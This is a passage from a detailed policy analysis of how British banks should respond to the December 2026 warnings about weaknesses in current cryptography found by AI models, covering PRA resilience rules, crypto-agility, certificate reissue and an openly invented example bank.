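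Neither American document bound British banks, but US deadlines affect large British banks indirectly because they have American customers and suppliers. President Trump had set deadlines in a June executive order on "advanced cryptographic attacks", but news reports disagree about what they are. Otto writes that the order moved the federal government's final deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin write that federal agencies still have until 2035 to finish, but must move their most valuable systems to post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031. The second account is more detailed and would explain why 2030 was reported as the deadline.

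Eight technology companies backed the agencies the same day. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle called on organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards and to speed up the transition "as soon as possible". They said they were working to help organisations and governments make the change, but gave no dates for their own products. A bank would need those dates most, because it cannot upgrade a cloud service until the provider does.

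Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare", according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Other specialists urged calm, saying they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly, Geller reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026).

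Much of the confusion was about which research the agencies meant. Anthropic had published the lattice papers less than two days earlier, and Otto presented the NSA's advisory as a response to them. Matishak and Martin were more cautious, noting that the NSA referred to several companies and that its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. The NSA told its most sensitive networks to move quickly to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so it is unlikely to have just lost confidence in them.

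### The response in London the same day

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, responded within hours. The NCSC said the American advisory reinforced the need for "urgent action", but that this action should follow its existing timetable.

Horne advised organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology dependencies to speed up their migration. A large bank has all three. He advised most others to concentrate on their general cyber security and take "a measured approach" to post-quantum cryptography. He suggested that any organisation could start at once by adopting the NCSC's recommended profiles for TLS, which specify the algorithms and settings a connection should use, and by finding out what its cloud provider was planning.

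The NCSC also asked the first group to prioritise work they could do before January 2031. Martin likewise gives the end of 2030 as the date for the highest-priority systems, a year earlier than Business Quarter's reading of the roadmap. A bank that had planned to finish its most important systems in December 2031 should therefore assume it has a year less.

The Systemic Resilience Council met for the first time that Wednesday. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England used the meeting to press financial institutions to move to post-quantum cryptography as quickly as possible.

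That account comes from a Reuters report of Friday 4 December, which relied on two people briefed on the discussions. PYMNTS later wrote that lenders were to move "as soon as possible", while The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026) describes pressure to adopt the technology "immediately". The PYMNTS wording is more plausible, because no large bank could replace its public-key cryptography immediately, and the Bank knows that. All three reports rely on the same two people, so they do not corroborate one another.

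The Bank did not publish a new deadline, and Business Quarter found no change to any statutory date. This leaves lenders a lot of room to interpret the message. A lender that plans to finish in 2030 and one that plans to finish in 2034 could both claim to be moving as fast as they can, and a supervisor would need to know each lender's systems well to judge either claim.

The American warning may have made the message more urgent, but the Bank was already calling for speed, as Clancy had reported two days earlier. The press accounts do not show whether the officials at the council's meeting knew about the secret findings.

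Somebody has to choose a common date for switching off the old signatures. A council like this can still do that, unlike pressure on individual lenders, because it brings together the banks and operators that would have to agree. It is not publicly known whether they discussed a date on 2 December.

### The NCSC's briefing on 3 December

On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers. This settled the question that the American documents had left open the day before. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

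It also gave British organisations a judgement from their own technical authority. That judgement may not have been fully independent, because the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the Americans and Whitehouse did not say how the NCSC had checked the result.

He was more reassuring about the danger than the Americans were. "There is no immediate threat," Martin quotes him as saying. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". He said people "should not worry about their bank account security".

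That is good news for customers, since criminals make most of the attempts to empty current accounts. It is less reassuring about payment systems and very large banks. A hostile state might want to disrupt these institutions or read their messages, and his phrase does not exclude attacks by states.

Whitehouse was much firmer about the timetable. He thought some organisations had come to see the dates as more optional than the NCSC intended. "These aren't optional," he said. He also rejected the excuse that a quantum computer able to break encryption "may never turn up". The dates were still advice rather than legal requirements, so this was a change of tone, but a supervisor can now quote him, as the NCSC's chief technology officer, to a board that wants to wait.

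He added that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically would get it without doing anything. This part of the migration has gone quickly because a few large companies control the main browsers and many of the servers. The figure probably refers to key agreement, because most certificates still carry older signatures. It is a poor guide to banks' own progress, since a browser update does not upgrade a signing key in a hardware security module or a private link to a payment system.

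The NCSC also published advice that week, *Cryptographic agility*, on preparing for the next change of algorithm. It told organisations that cryptography was "developing more quickly than we are used to" and that agility should be part of their migration. Whitehouse had already said so in his statement on the lattice papers.

### NIST prepares to shorten its timetable

NIST published a short statement on 3 December, after 10 p.m. in London. NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also said that it and other cryptographers urgently needed to review their projections, because AI was producing more capable tools for analysing cryptography.

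Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, according to the rest of the statement, NIST was assessing whether its current quantum-vulnerable standards were still adequate. It would soon publish a faster timetable for withdrawing them than its earlier draft, which ran to 2035.

NIST has no authority over British banks, but a new timetable would soon affect them through their suppliers. Companies that sell software and security hardware worldwide usually follow NIST's standards, and few would want to maintain a separate product for Britain with older cryptography. If NIST brings its dates forward, British banks may get post-quantum products and lose support for older ones sooner. The NCSC's dates could then matter less than the suppliers' dates.

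Soghoian, a specialist in privacy and security, also criticises what NIST left out. NIST did not name an algorithm, and its expression of confidence seems to apply only to the lattice papers, though a reader could easily take it as a verdict on everything that happened that week.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December

On Saturday Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI acknowledged that the discoveries were theirs. They said in a joint statement that, in recent months, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models.

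The companies described the findings only in general terms. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so they are not programming errors that a supplier could patch. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematical principles, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

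The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to make public and when. They confirmed that the NSA's announcement of 2 December was about these discoveries. They did not disclose the algorithms affected, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Several outsiders published guesses during the week, but neither the agencies nor the companies have confirmed any of them.

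The companies' plans for their own systems may be the most informative part of the statement. They were bringing forward the migration of these systems "from several years out to the first half of 2027", and would finish critical systems sooner. That left less than seven months until the end of June 2027, compared with just over four years until the end of 2030, when the NCSC wants the highest-priority systems finished.

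The two companies know what the weaknesses are, so their haste is some evidence that the findings matter. But a bank doesn't necessarily need the same date. AI companies are attractive targets for foreign intelligence services, and these two also had reputations to protect after announcing weaknesses that everyone else has to deal with. Their task is also easier, because a company founded in the past dozen or so years has few old systems and does not have to wait for millions of payment cards to expire or for a foreign bank to update its software.

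### Should the details stay secret?

The companies defended both the research and the secrecy. They said they test what their models can do to cryptography before releasing them because an early discovery gives defenders time to act. They cited the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

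Goldwasser's point supports doing the research, but it also implies that withholding the details only delays adversaries who can make similar discoveries themselves. The companies' own experience suggests that the delay may be short, because two research groups found weaknesses separately within a few months. The companies did not say whether these were the same weaknesses, in which case a third group might well find them too, or different ones, which would mean there was more than one to find.

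Soghoian argues that the secrecy causes problems of its own. People who know the details have promised not to reveal them, and academic cryptographers have said little, so everyone else has to rely on fragments that may be wrong. Soghoian fears that organisations will panic and rush into upgrades they have not planned or tested. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA had found the weaknesses earlier and kept them for its own use. The post offers no evidence that the agency had, and Soghoian acknowledges that only people with access to classified information could know.

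Secrecy makes it harder for a bank to decide what to replace first, but the replacement should be the same, because the companies say the post-quantum standards are unaffected. Suppose a bank has 40 critical links and can migrate ten a year. Ten of the 40 are protected by a method with a newly discovered weakness, but the bank does not know which method it is. If it knew, it could replace all ten in the first year. Without that information, it would replace two or three of them that year on average, and the last might have to wait until the fourth year.

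An attacker could use the same information. Even naming an algorithm would tell other researchers where to look, and a company with a capable model could use it to start looking at once. Governments sometimes brief important institutions in confidence for this reason, but none of that week's official statements describes such a briefing for British banks. Even after a briefing, a bank might struggle to act on the information without revealing it, because it would have to ask suppliers and counterparties to change a particular method quickly.

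### The two sets of findings compared

The two sets of findings concern different cryptography, and the public knows far more about one than the other. Casual readers of the news could easily have missed the difference and concluded that Anthropic had broken encryption on Monday and that the NSA had confirmed it on Wednesday.

| | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| What they affect | The structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new post-quantum standards | Some unnamed cryptography in current use, but not the post-quantum standards |
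| What is published | Four papers with computer-checked proofs | A general description, without algorithms, methods or exact dates of discovery |
| How practical they are | Far beyond any realistic computer at the sizes in use | No immediate threat, according to the companies and the NCSC; the cost of an attack and the equipment it needs are secret |
| What they imply for migration | Continue, choose the highest security level each system can support, and make methods easy to replace | Move to the post-quantum standards sooner |

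If a bank's managers confused the two and believed that the secret weaknesses were in ML-KEM, they might pause the migration until NIST had a better standard. The bank would then keep using the older methods, some of which have the weaknesses the companies found. Based on the lattice papers alone, the Cryptography Incident Review Group had already advised against delay, and the withheld findings make that advice more urgent.

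Outsiders can also test only the lattice claims. Anyone with enough mathematical training can read the lattice papers, and the review group calculated for itself how many operations the attack would need. For the withheld findings, a bank has to trust the companies, the American agencies and the NCSC. They all agree that the weaknesses are real and pose no immediate danger, but they had shared information with one another before speaking, so their agreement is weaker evidence than several independent assessments would be.

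### How fast should banks move?

By the end of the week, British banks had received differing advice on how quickly to act. The NSA wanted immediate acceleration, and NIST wanted it to be aggressive. The NCSC wanted urgent action without a change to the timetable, and the Bank reportedly wanted lenders to move as fast as possible.

The NSA and the NCSC differed partly because they were addressing different audiences. The NSA was addressing the operators of classified networks, whose information may have to stay secret for decades and whose likely attackers are foreign states. It can also influence what new equipment those operators buy, because they must follow its purchasing rules. The NCSC has to advise the whole country, from the largest bank to a small charity whose software will mostly update itself. Telling all of them to hurry would send many to the same scarce specialists, and some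 would break working systems for little benefit.

The press accounts do not give the Bank's reasons for addressing lenders on 2 December, but Business Quarter's account suggests two. The work requires a lot of coordination, and many banks share suppliers, so a delay at one supplier can hold back several banks.

The three institutions disagree about whether the existing dates are still right. NIST has said that its own dates need revising. The NCSC has kept its dates and is trying to make organisations take them seriously. The Bank appears to think the dates are too late for important lenders, but it has not published different ones.

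By Mosca's rule, a bank can already be late even if a usable attack is still years away, so the claim that there is no immediate threat does not show that banks have enough time. Only people who have seen the findings can estimate how many years attackers would need, and they have not published an estimate.

Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, argued that people were reading too much into the advisories. In a post that Soghoian summarises, he called the migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. That seems fair on the public evidence. Officials would probably have told banks to switch some systems off that week if they expected attacks soon, and none did. But the companies' own target of mid-2027 and NIST's planned revision suggest that the old dates allow too much time for a bank's most important systems. A large bank would be sensible to aim to finish migrating those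 systems before the end of 2030, while leaving enough time to test them.

### The costs of haste and delay

Soghoian expects a rushed migration to cost far more than a planned one and warns that it could take important systems out of service. The post compares the danger with the year 2000 problem, when organisations had years to plan and test corrections to software that stored years as two digits. Nobody is yet known to have used the weaknesses in an attack, so the most likely early harm to a bank from the discoveries may be an outage caused by its own migration.

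Delay also costs money, as the NSA's warning about new equipment shows. Suppose a bank buys a security device at the start of 2027 and expects it to last seven years. If the device cannot run the post-quantum methods and the bank has to replace it by the end of 2030, the bank will get only four years of use and lose three-sevenths of the device's value. Asking suppliers for post-quantum support before signing a contract costs much less than replacing the device early, and a bank can start doing so at once, whatever the secret findings turn out to be.

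The money also has to come from budgets that must cover other work. In its November report, the Bank listed the encryption transition alongside investment in AI, in tokenisation (recording assets such as bonds as digital tokens), and in keeping critical services available during severe disruption. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing certificates, told Otto that the work would be hardest for organisations without the funding or staff to keep up. Keyfactor would profit from a faster migration, but smaller British banks do face this problem. They use many of the same payment systems as the large banks, and those systems must keep accepting the old methods until the smaller banks are ready.

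## What a bank's contingency plan for failing encryption has to cover

A contingency plan has to satisfy rules that took effect on 31 March 2022. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could meet these rules in a serious disruption. The PRA explains what it expects of banks and insurers in supervisory statement SS1/21. The rules cover the services that firms provide, and firms can choose which technology to use.

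### Duties that already apply

A bank must list its important business services, which are those it provides to people outside the bank and whose disruption could threaten its safety and soundness or, for larger firms, the stability of the British financial system. Customer payments would normally qualify, but the bank's own payroll would not. The bank must also document the technology behind each important service. Although the PRA does not say so explicitly, good documentation of the payments service would cover its cryptography, including the encryption it shares with other services.

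For each service, the board approves an impact tolerance, the longest disruption the bank can bear. The PRA tells firms to assume that a disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability when they set this limit. A bank therefore can't use uncertainty about the likelihood of a mathematical break as a reason to put off the work.

The bank must be able to stay within its tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios, and must test this regularly. Bailey told MPs in July that frontier AI raises the bar for what counts as severe but plausible. He was discussing faster cyber attacks, but after the warnings of December 2026 a bank would also struggle to call the failure of one widely used cryptographic method implausible. The failure of every public-key method on the same day may be too extreme, and the PRA does not require firms to stay within tolerance in scenarios that are. It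 still wants them to test some scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerances, so that managers know the limits. Payment systems and other market infrastructure must meet a stricter standard, "extreme" but plausible scenarios, according to the PRA's *PS6/21*.

A bank does not meet its duty by keeping a service running on unreliable data, because the PRA does not count such a service as within tolerance. The PRA also accepts that suspending a service may do less harm than continuing it. This matters most for signatures, because if they fail, a bank could keep a payment service running without being able to tell genuine instructions from forged ones.

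SS1/21's chapters on services, tolerances, mapping and testing do not mention cryptography. The PRA's *SS2/21*, on outsourcing, does list "encryption and key management" among the controls that may protect data held by suppliers, and the PRA expects firms to make sure that someone keeps the keys secure. But the chapter on data security sets no expectations about which algorithms to use or how quickly a firm should be able to replace one.

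The PRA accepts that rapid technological change may be a reason for missing a tolerance, but a bank that had done nothing to prepare for the change would find that argument hard to make.

### Suppliers and the critical third parties regime

The PRA holds a bank to its tolerances even when a supplier runs the service. For important outsourcing contracts, it expects the bank and the supplier to keep and test contingency plans. The bank also needs a "stressed exit" plan, for example to bring the work in-house or move it to a back-up provider if the supplier becomes insolvent. Before choosing a back-up provider, the bank should ask which cryptographic methods that provider uses.

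On 10 July 2026 the Treasury designated the first four critical third parties, units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), regulators began overseeing them three days later because a failure at one could affect many firms or markets at once. Tech Monitor reports that the four must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents.

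All four companies' groups signed the joint statement of 2 December, which gave no dates for their products. Under the regime, the regulators can demand information from the four companies about the services that the financial system depends on, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. The regulators could use that power to obtain the dates.

The Treasury intends to designate only a small number of suppliers under the UK's critical third parties (CTP) regime, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, and designation does not reduce a bank's own responsibility. From 18 March 2027, new reporting rules should give regulators a better view of incidents and of the suppliers that firms share.

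Small banks are accountable for repairs that only their suppliers can make, and they may find these hard to plan for. The PRA recognises that providers of standardised services find it harder to meet one customer's special requests. But *SS2/21* allows firms to run "pooled audits", in which several customers examine the same supplier together. If ten small banks ask a software company when it will support a second signature method, it will find them harder to ignore than a single bank. A small bank's plan can be short, but it needs to list each supplier's methods and dates, and say which connections the bank will restrict or close if an update comes late.

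### Finding the method and deciding what to do

In an emergency, a bank first has to find every place where it uses the affected method. The migration inventory is a start, but it should also link each use to a supplier and a business service, so that staff can search for, say, every signature made with one method on a payment link. The PRA expects firms to update their maps of important services at least once a year, which is not often enough for certificates that renew automatically every few weeks. The inventory therefore needs to take much of its information from automatic scans.

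The plan must also name the decision makers, as the PRA expects in SS1/21. SS1/21 gives overall responsibility for operational resilience to the chief operations executive, where a firm has one. A bank might divide the decisions as follows.

| Trigger | Who decides | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish an attack that is far too costly to carry out | Head of cryptography | Checks which systems use the method and changes nothing in live services |
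| An authority brings forward a withdrawal date, or warns of a weakness without details | Chief operations executive | Reorders the migration and stops buying equipment that it cannot upgrade |
| An authority tells users to stop relying on a method, or someone demonstrates a practical attack | Chief operations executive, with authority the board gave in advance | Starts emergency replacement and temporary protections |
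| The bank finds payments that have valid signatures but that the supposed sender never made | Duty incident manager | Suspends the affected link at once and alerts senior managers |

The lattice papers would have set off the first trigger, and the withheld findings the second.

The last trigger is difficult to spot because a forged signature passes the bank's usual check, so staff have to look for evidence elsewhere. They could compare the payments the bank received with a list the sender supplies through a separate channel, and do this hourly instead of at the end of the day. Shepherd reports that Braddick said in November that regulators need confidence that firms can "detect, contain and recover quickly from incidents".

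A bank can plan before anyone has named the weakness by considering what an algorithm is used for and how much notice the bank would have to replace it. It can decide what to do if a key-agreement method has years left, or if a signature method has weeks, and add the algorithm's name once it is known. The inventory, the decision rights and the procedure for replacing certificates are the same in most cases. But the bank cannot prepare a replacement that nobody has yet built into its products.

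### Making cryptography replaceable

In a rigid system, the payment application contains its own RSA code, and the database reserves 256 bytes for an RSA-2048 signature. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes and will not fit, so engineers have to change the application, the database and every program that reads from it.

In an agile system, the application sends the payment to a shared signing service, which looks up the current method in a policy table, signs the payment and attaches a label naming the method. The receiver checks that the named method is on its approved list and then verifies the signature. To change methods, engineers install the new one at every receiver, add it to the approved lists and switch the signing service over. They then remove the old method from the lists, because until they do, receivers will still accept signatures forged with it.

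Estonia showed the value of this in 2017, after researchers found that the chips in about 750,000 national identity cards generated weak RSA keys. The fault was in the chip maker's software, not in RSA itself, but cardholders still needed a different kind of key. The chips already supported elliptic-curve keys, so the authorities could suspend the old certificates and let people update their cards, many of them online, instead of replacing them.

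Agility adds complexity because it requires more code and more settings, and one mistake in a shared policy table could stop all of a bank's payments. The bank can limit the danger by approving only two or three methods for each function, requiring two people to authorise a change, and trying each change on a small group of machines before extending it. The extra complexity is easier to justify for a payment link that will be in use for 15 years than for a simple device that the bank can replace cheaply, which may not need agility at all.

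A hybrid scheme gives the bank more time. When an app opens a hybrid connection, the phone sends an elliptic-curve value and an ML-KEM public key. The server replies with its elliptic-curve value and a random secret encrypted with the ML-KEM key. Both sides then combine the elliptic-curve and ML-KEM secrets into one session key. With ML-KEM-768, the middle version, the exchange adds about 2,300 bytes to the handshake, which a phone can handle easily but which may exceed the limit on an old device with fixed message sizes.

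For signatures, the sender signs the message twice, and the receiver must accept it only if both signatures are valid. In either case, the bank still has to replace the broken half, but can do it on a schedule instead of overnight.

### Reissuing certificates and protecting payments in the meantime

If a signature method fails, the bank has to replace every certificate that depends on it, in this order.

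1. The certificate authority creates a new root key with the replacement method, and everyone who checks certificates installs it.
2. Each of the bank's machines or hardware modules generates a new key pair and sends the public half to the authority.
3. The authority confirms the machine's identity by a route that does not rely on the old signatures, and issues a certificate.
4. Staff or software install the certificate, restart the service and test the connection.
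5. Everyone who checks certificates stops accepting the old method.

An attacker who can forge the certificate authority's signature can create new certificates, so cancelling the old ones one by one is not enough. Attackers could also forge software updates, so the bank should give important machines a second way to check updates, such as the hash-based signature scheme SLH-DSA.

While the replacement is under way, symmetric cryptography can protect the most important links. The two ends share a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a short tag for each message, called a message authentication code. The receiver computes the tag again and rejects the message if the two tags differ. People have to deliver the keys securely beforehand. If 40 banks each needed a separate key for every other bank, they would need 780 keys, compared with 40 if they all sent messages through one operator.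 A tag is also weaker evidence of who sent a message than a signature, since either end could have produced it.

A bank can also take cruder temporary measures, such as using private lines, lowering its payment limits, holding unusual payments for an hour, or phoning a business customer on a number it already has. Each measure reduces the number of payments the bank can handle.

The payment system's operator and the banks should also agree in advance on a replacement encryption method, a period in which receivers accept both the old and new methods, who sets the date when that period ends, and what happens to a bank that misses the date. Banks' contracts with suppliers need similar terms.

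The PRA expects firms to prepare communications that reduce harm and support confidence. A bank should tell customers in plain language which services have changed and what they must do. It should also warn them that it will never ask for a password to "upgrade" encryption, since fraudsters would quickly send messages asking for one. If attackers might be able to imitate its website, the bank also needs to reach customers through branches, post and broadcast media.

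Rehearsing the plan shows whether it works fast enough. In SS1/21 the PRA allows paper exercises, simulations and tests on live systems, as long as the test does not create a material risk of disruption. A bank could time an inventory search, replace 1,000 certificates in a test network, and then move one live link to its second method on a quiet weekend. In 2025 an FCA group of up to 140 firms discussed two related problems, recovery at scale and the security implications of quantum computing, according to the FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025* (2026).

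### An invented bank

Calderbrook is an imaginary medium-sized British bank. All the figures in its three cases are invented.

| Feature of Calderbrook Bank | Number |
|---|---|
| Systems that use public-key cryptography | 600 |
| Of these, systems that use public-key key agreement | 400 |
| Certificates | 48,000 |
| Customers' phones with a registered signing key | 2 million |
| Suppliers whose products contain cryptography | 150 |
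| Systems its engineers can change individually in a month | 10 |
| Impact tolerance for outgoing payments | 24 hours |

### A key-agreement method with three years left

In the first case, the authorities announce that nobody should use a particular key-agreement method after 36 months. They believe a practical attack is about five years away. All 400 of Calderbrook's key-agreement systems use the method. Changing ten a month will take the bank 40 months, so 40 systems will miss the deadline.

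The order of work makes a large difference. Suppose 50 of the systems carry data that must stay secret for ten years or more. The bank finishes these in five months if it changes them first, but about half will still be unchanged after 20 months if it ignores sensitivity.

If Calderbrook cut back on tests to try to save the missing four months, it would run the same risk of outages that Bailey described for hurried software repairs. If one careful change in 200 disrupts a service, the bank can expect two disruptions from 400 changes, or ten if hurried work raises the rate to one in 40. With an attack thought to be years away, it would do better to keep testing and put the last 40 systems behind gateways. A gateway makes a hybrid connection to the outside world and passes the traffic to the old system over a short internal line.

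The schedule depends on suppliers. If 120 of the systems need updates from 45 suppliers, and 15 of those suppliers have given no date, Calderbrook may have engineers available but nothing for them to install. It can bring other systems forward for a while, but the late updates will arrive together near the end of the schedule.

The plan cannot protect data that an attacker has already recorded. A mortgage application that was sent a year before the announcement and is sensitive for ten years has to stay secret until year 9, but someone with a recording could read it from year 5. Calderbrook can encrypt its own copy again, but not the attacker's. It can warn the customer and change any passwords and account numbers that appeared in the traffic, but it cannot change a date of birth or a medical history.

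This harm would not breach an impact tolerance, because every payment would have arrived on time. A board that looked only at hours of disruption could conclude that the plan had worked.

### A signature method withdrawn in three weeks

In the second case, the NCSC advises everyone to stop trusting a signature method within 21 days. Calderbrook's inventory lists 30,000 certificates that use it. Software can replace 28,000 of these in a week, at 4,000 a day. Staff must replace the other 2,000 by hand, mostly in hardware modules and network equipment. At 50 a day that takes 40 days, so 950 will remain at the deadline.

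Calderbrook replaces the 200 certificates on its payment links first, and finishes in four days. But it can't use them until the payment system's operator is able to accept the new signatures, which will take the operator 42 days.

That leaves a gap of 21 days, while the impact tolerance is 24 hours. If the bank and the operator have already exchanged symmetric keys and tested message authentication codes, they can keep payments moving, perhaps with lower limits. Otherwise, Calderbrook must either suspend payments or accept signatures that someone might be able to forge. The authorities would probably prefer to keep payments running under tight controls, because a three-week stop would do enormous damage. But the bank could not claim to be within its tolerance, in the PRA's terms, while the integrity of the payments was in doubt.

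The objection that one bank cannot switch alone is largely right. A bank can prepare its own side and press for a shared fallback before the emergency, but only the operator and the other banks can make that fallback work.

Replacing the signing keys on customers' phones is a separate problem. Calderbrook cannot rely on an old key to approve a new one, because an attacker might forge the old key's signature and register a different phone. It could ask customers to hold their bank card against the phone, since it can authenticate the card's chip with a symmetric key. If 90% of customers do this within three weeks, 200,000 will remain. Branches and call centres that can handle 5,000 a day will need another 40 days, and those customers will have limited access in the meantime.

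Calderbrook's figures also depend on its certificate authority being able to issue 4,000 certificates a day. In a real withdrawal, every other customer of that authority would be requesting certificates at the same time.

### A new standard that fails halfway through migration

In the third case, Calderbrook has moved 200 of its 400 key-agreement systems to ML-KEM when researchers find a practical way to break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer. Of the 200, 150 combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method and 50 use ML-KEM alone.

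The older elliptic-curve method still protects the 150 hybrid connections. They are no longer protected against a future quantum computer, so recordings of their traffic are again a concern, but the bank has time to act. The other 50 connections lack the elliptic-curve method. Engineers can add it to 40 of them in a week through a shared component, but the remaining ten have ML-KEM written into a supplier's product that will take nine months to change. Calderbrook has to put those ten behind gateways or disconnect them, and must treat anything they sent over outside networks as readable.

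All 400 systems now need a different post-quantum method. Changing them one at a time would take engineers 40 months. But suppose 300 of them use the shared component, which lets the bank change and test 50 a month. Those 300 take six months, and the other 100 take ten months at the usual pace of ten a month. If the bank works on both groups at once, agility shortens the job from 40 months to ten.

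Neither figure includes the wait for a replacement. HQC, the backup NIST has chosen that doesn't rely on lattices, would be an obvious candidate, but if suppliers took two years to support it, even an agile bank would have to wait. Until then, the hybrids would depend entirely on their older algorithm and would offer no protection if that failed too.

For the 200 systems that have not yet moved, Calderbrook should stop installing ML-KEM but continue the rest of the migration. Its engineers can still move applications to the shared component, complete the inventory and make room for larger keys, all of which the next standard will probably require.

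### Rebuilding systems and a stand-in facility

In his July letter, Bailey gave two examples of stronger ways to recover: a "bare metal rebuild" in an isolated environment and a "stand-in facility" providing a minimum level of service. He was thinking of attacks on software, and neither option automatically solves a problem in the cryptography itself.

In a bare metal rebuild, staff start with empty machines and reinstall the operating system, applications and data from copies they trust. This removes malicious software, including any that got in through a forged update. If the copies contain the failed method, the rebuilt systems will have the same weakness, so a rebuild helps most once the bank has a tested version of its software with the replacement method. Staff also need to confirm that the copies are genuine without relying on the failed signatures. They could check each file's SHA-2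 fingerprint against one that the bank recorded earlier and kept offline.

A stand-in facility might handle only urgent payments and cash withdrawals while the main systems are unavailable. If it uses the same public-key method as those systems, both will become unsafe at the same time. Its designers could avoid this by using a different kind of cryptography, such as symmetric keys that participants exchange in person. Symmetric keys would be practical because a minimum service has fewer connections and can run through one operator.

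Even if they never used such a facility, banks would have to pay for it, renew its keys and practise switching to it. It would also give attackers a new target. But it could cover the 21-day gap in Calderbrook's second case, which none of the bank's own preparations could close. Smaller banks would pay less if the industry shared one facility. Bailey presented both ideas as options under consideration, so a bank writing its plan in December 2026 could not count on either.
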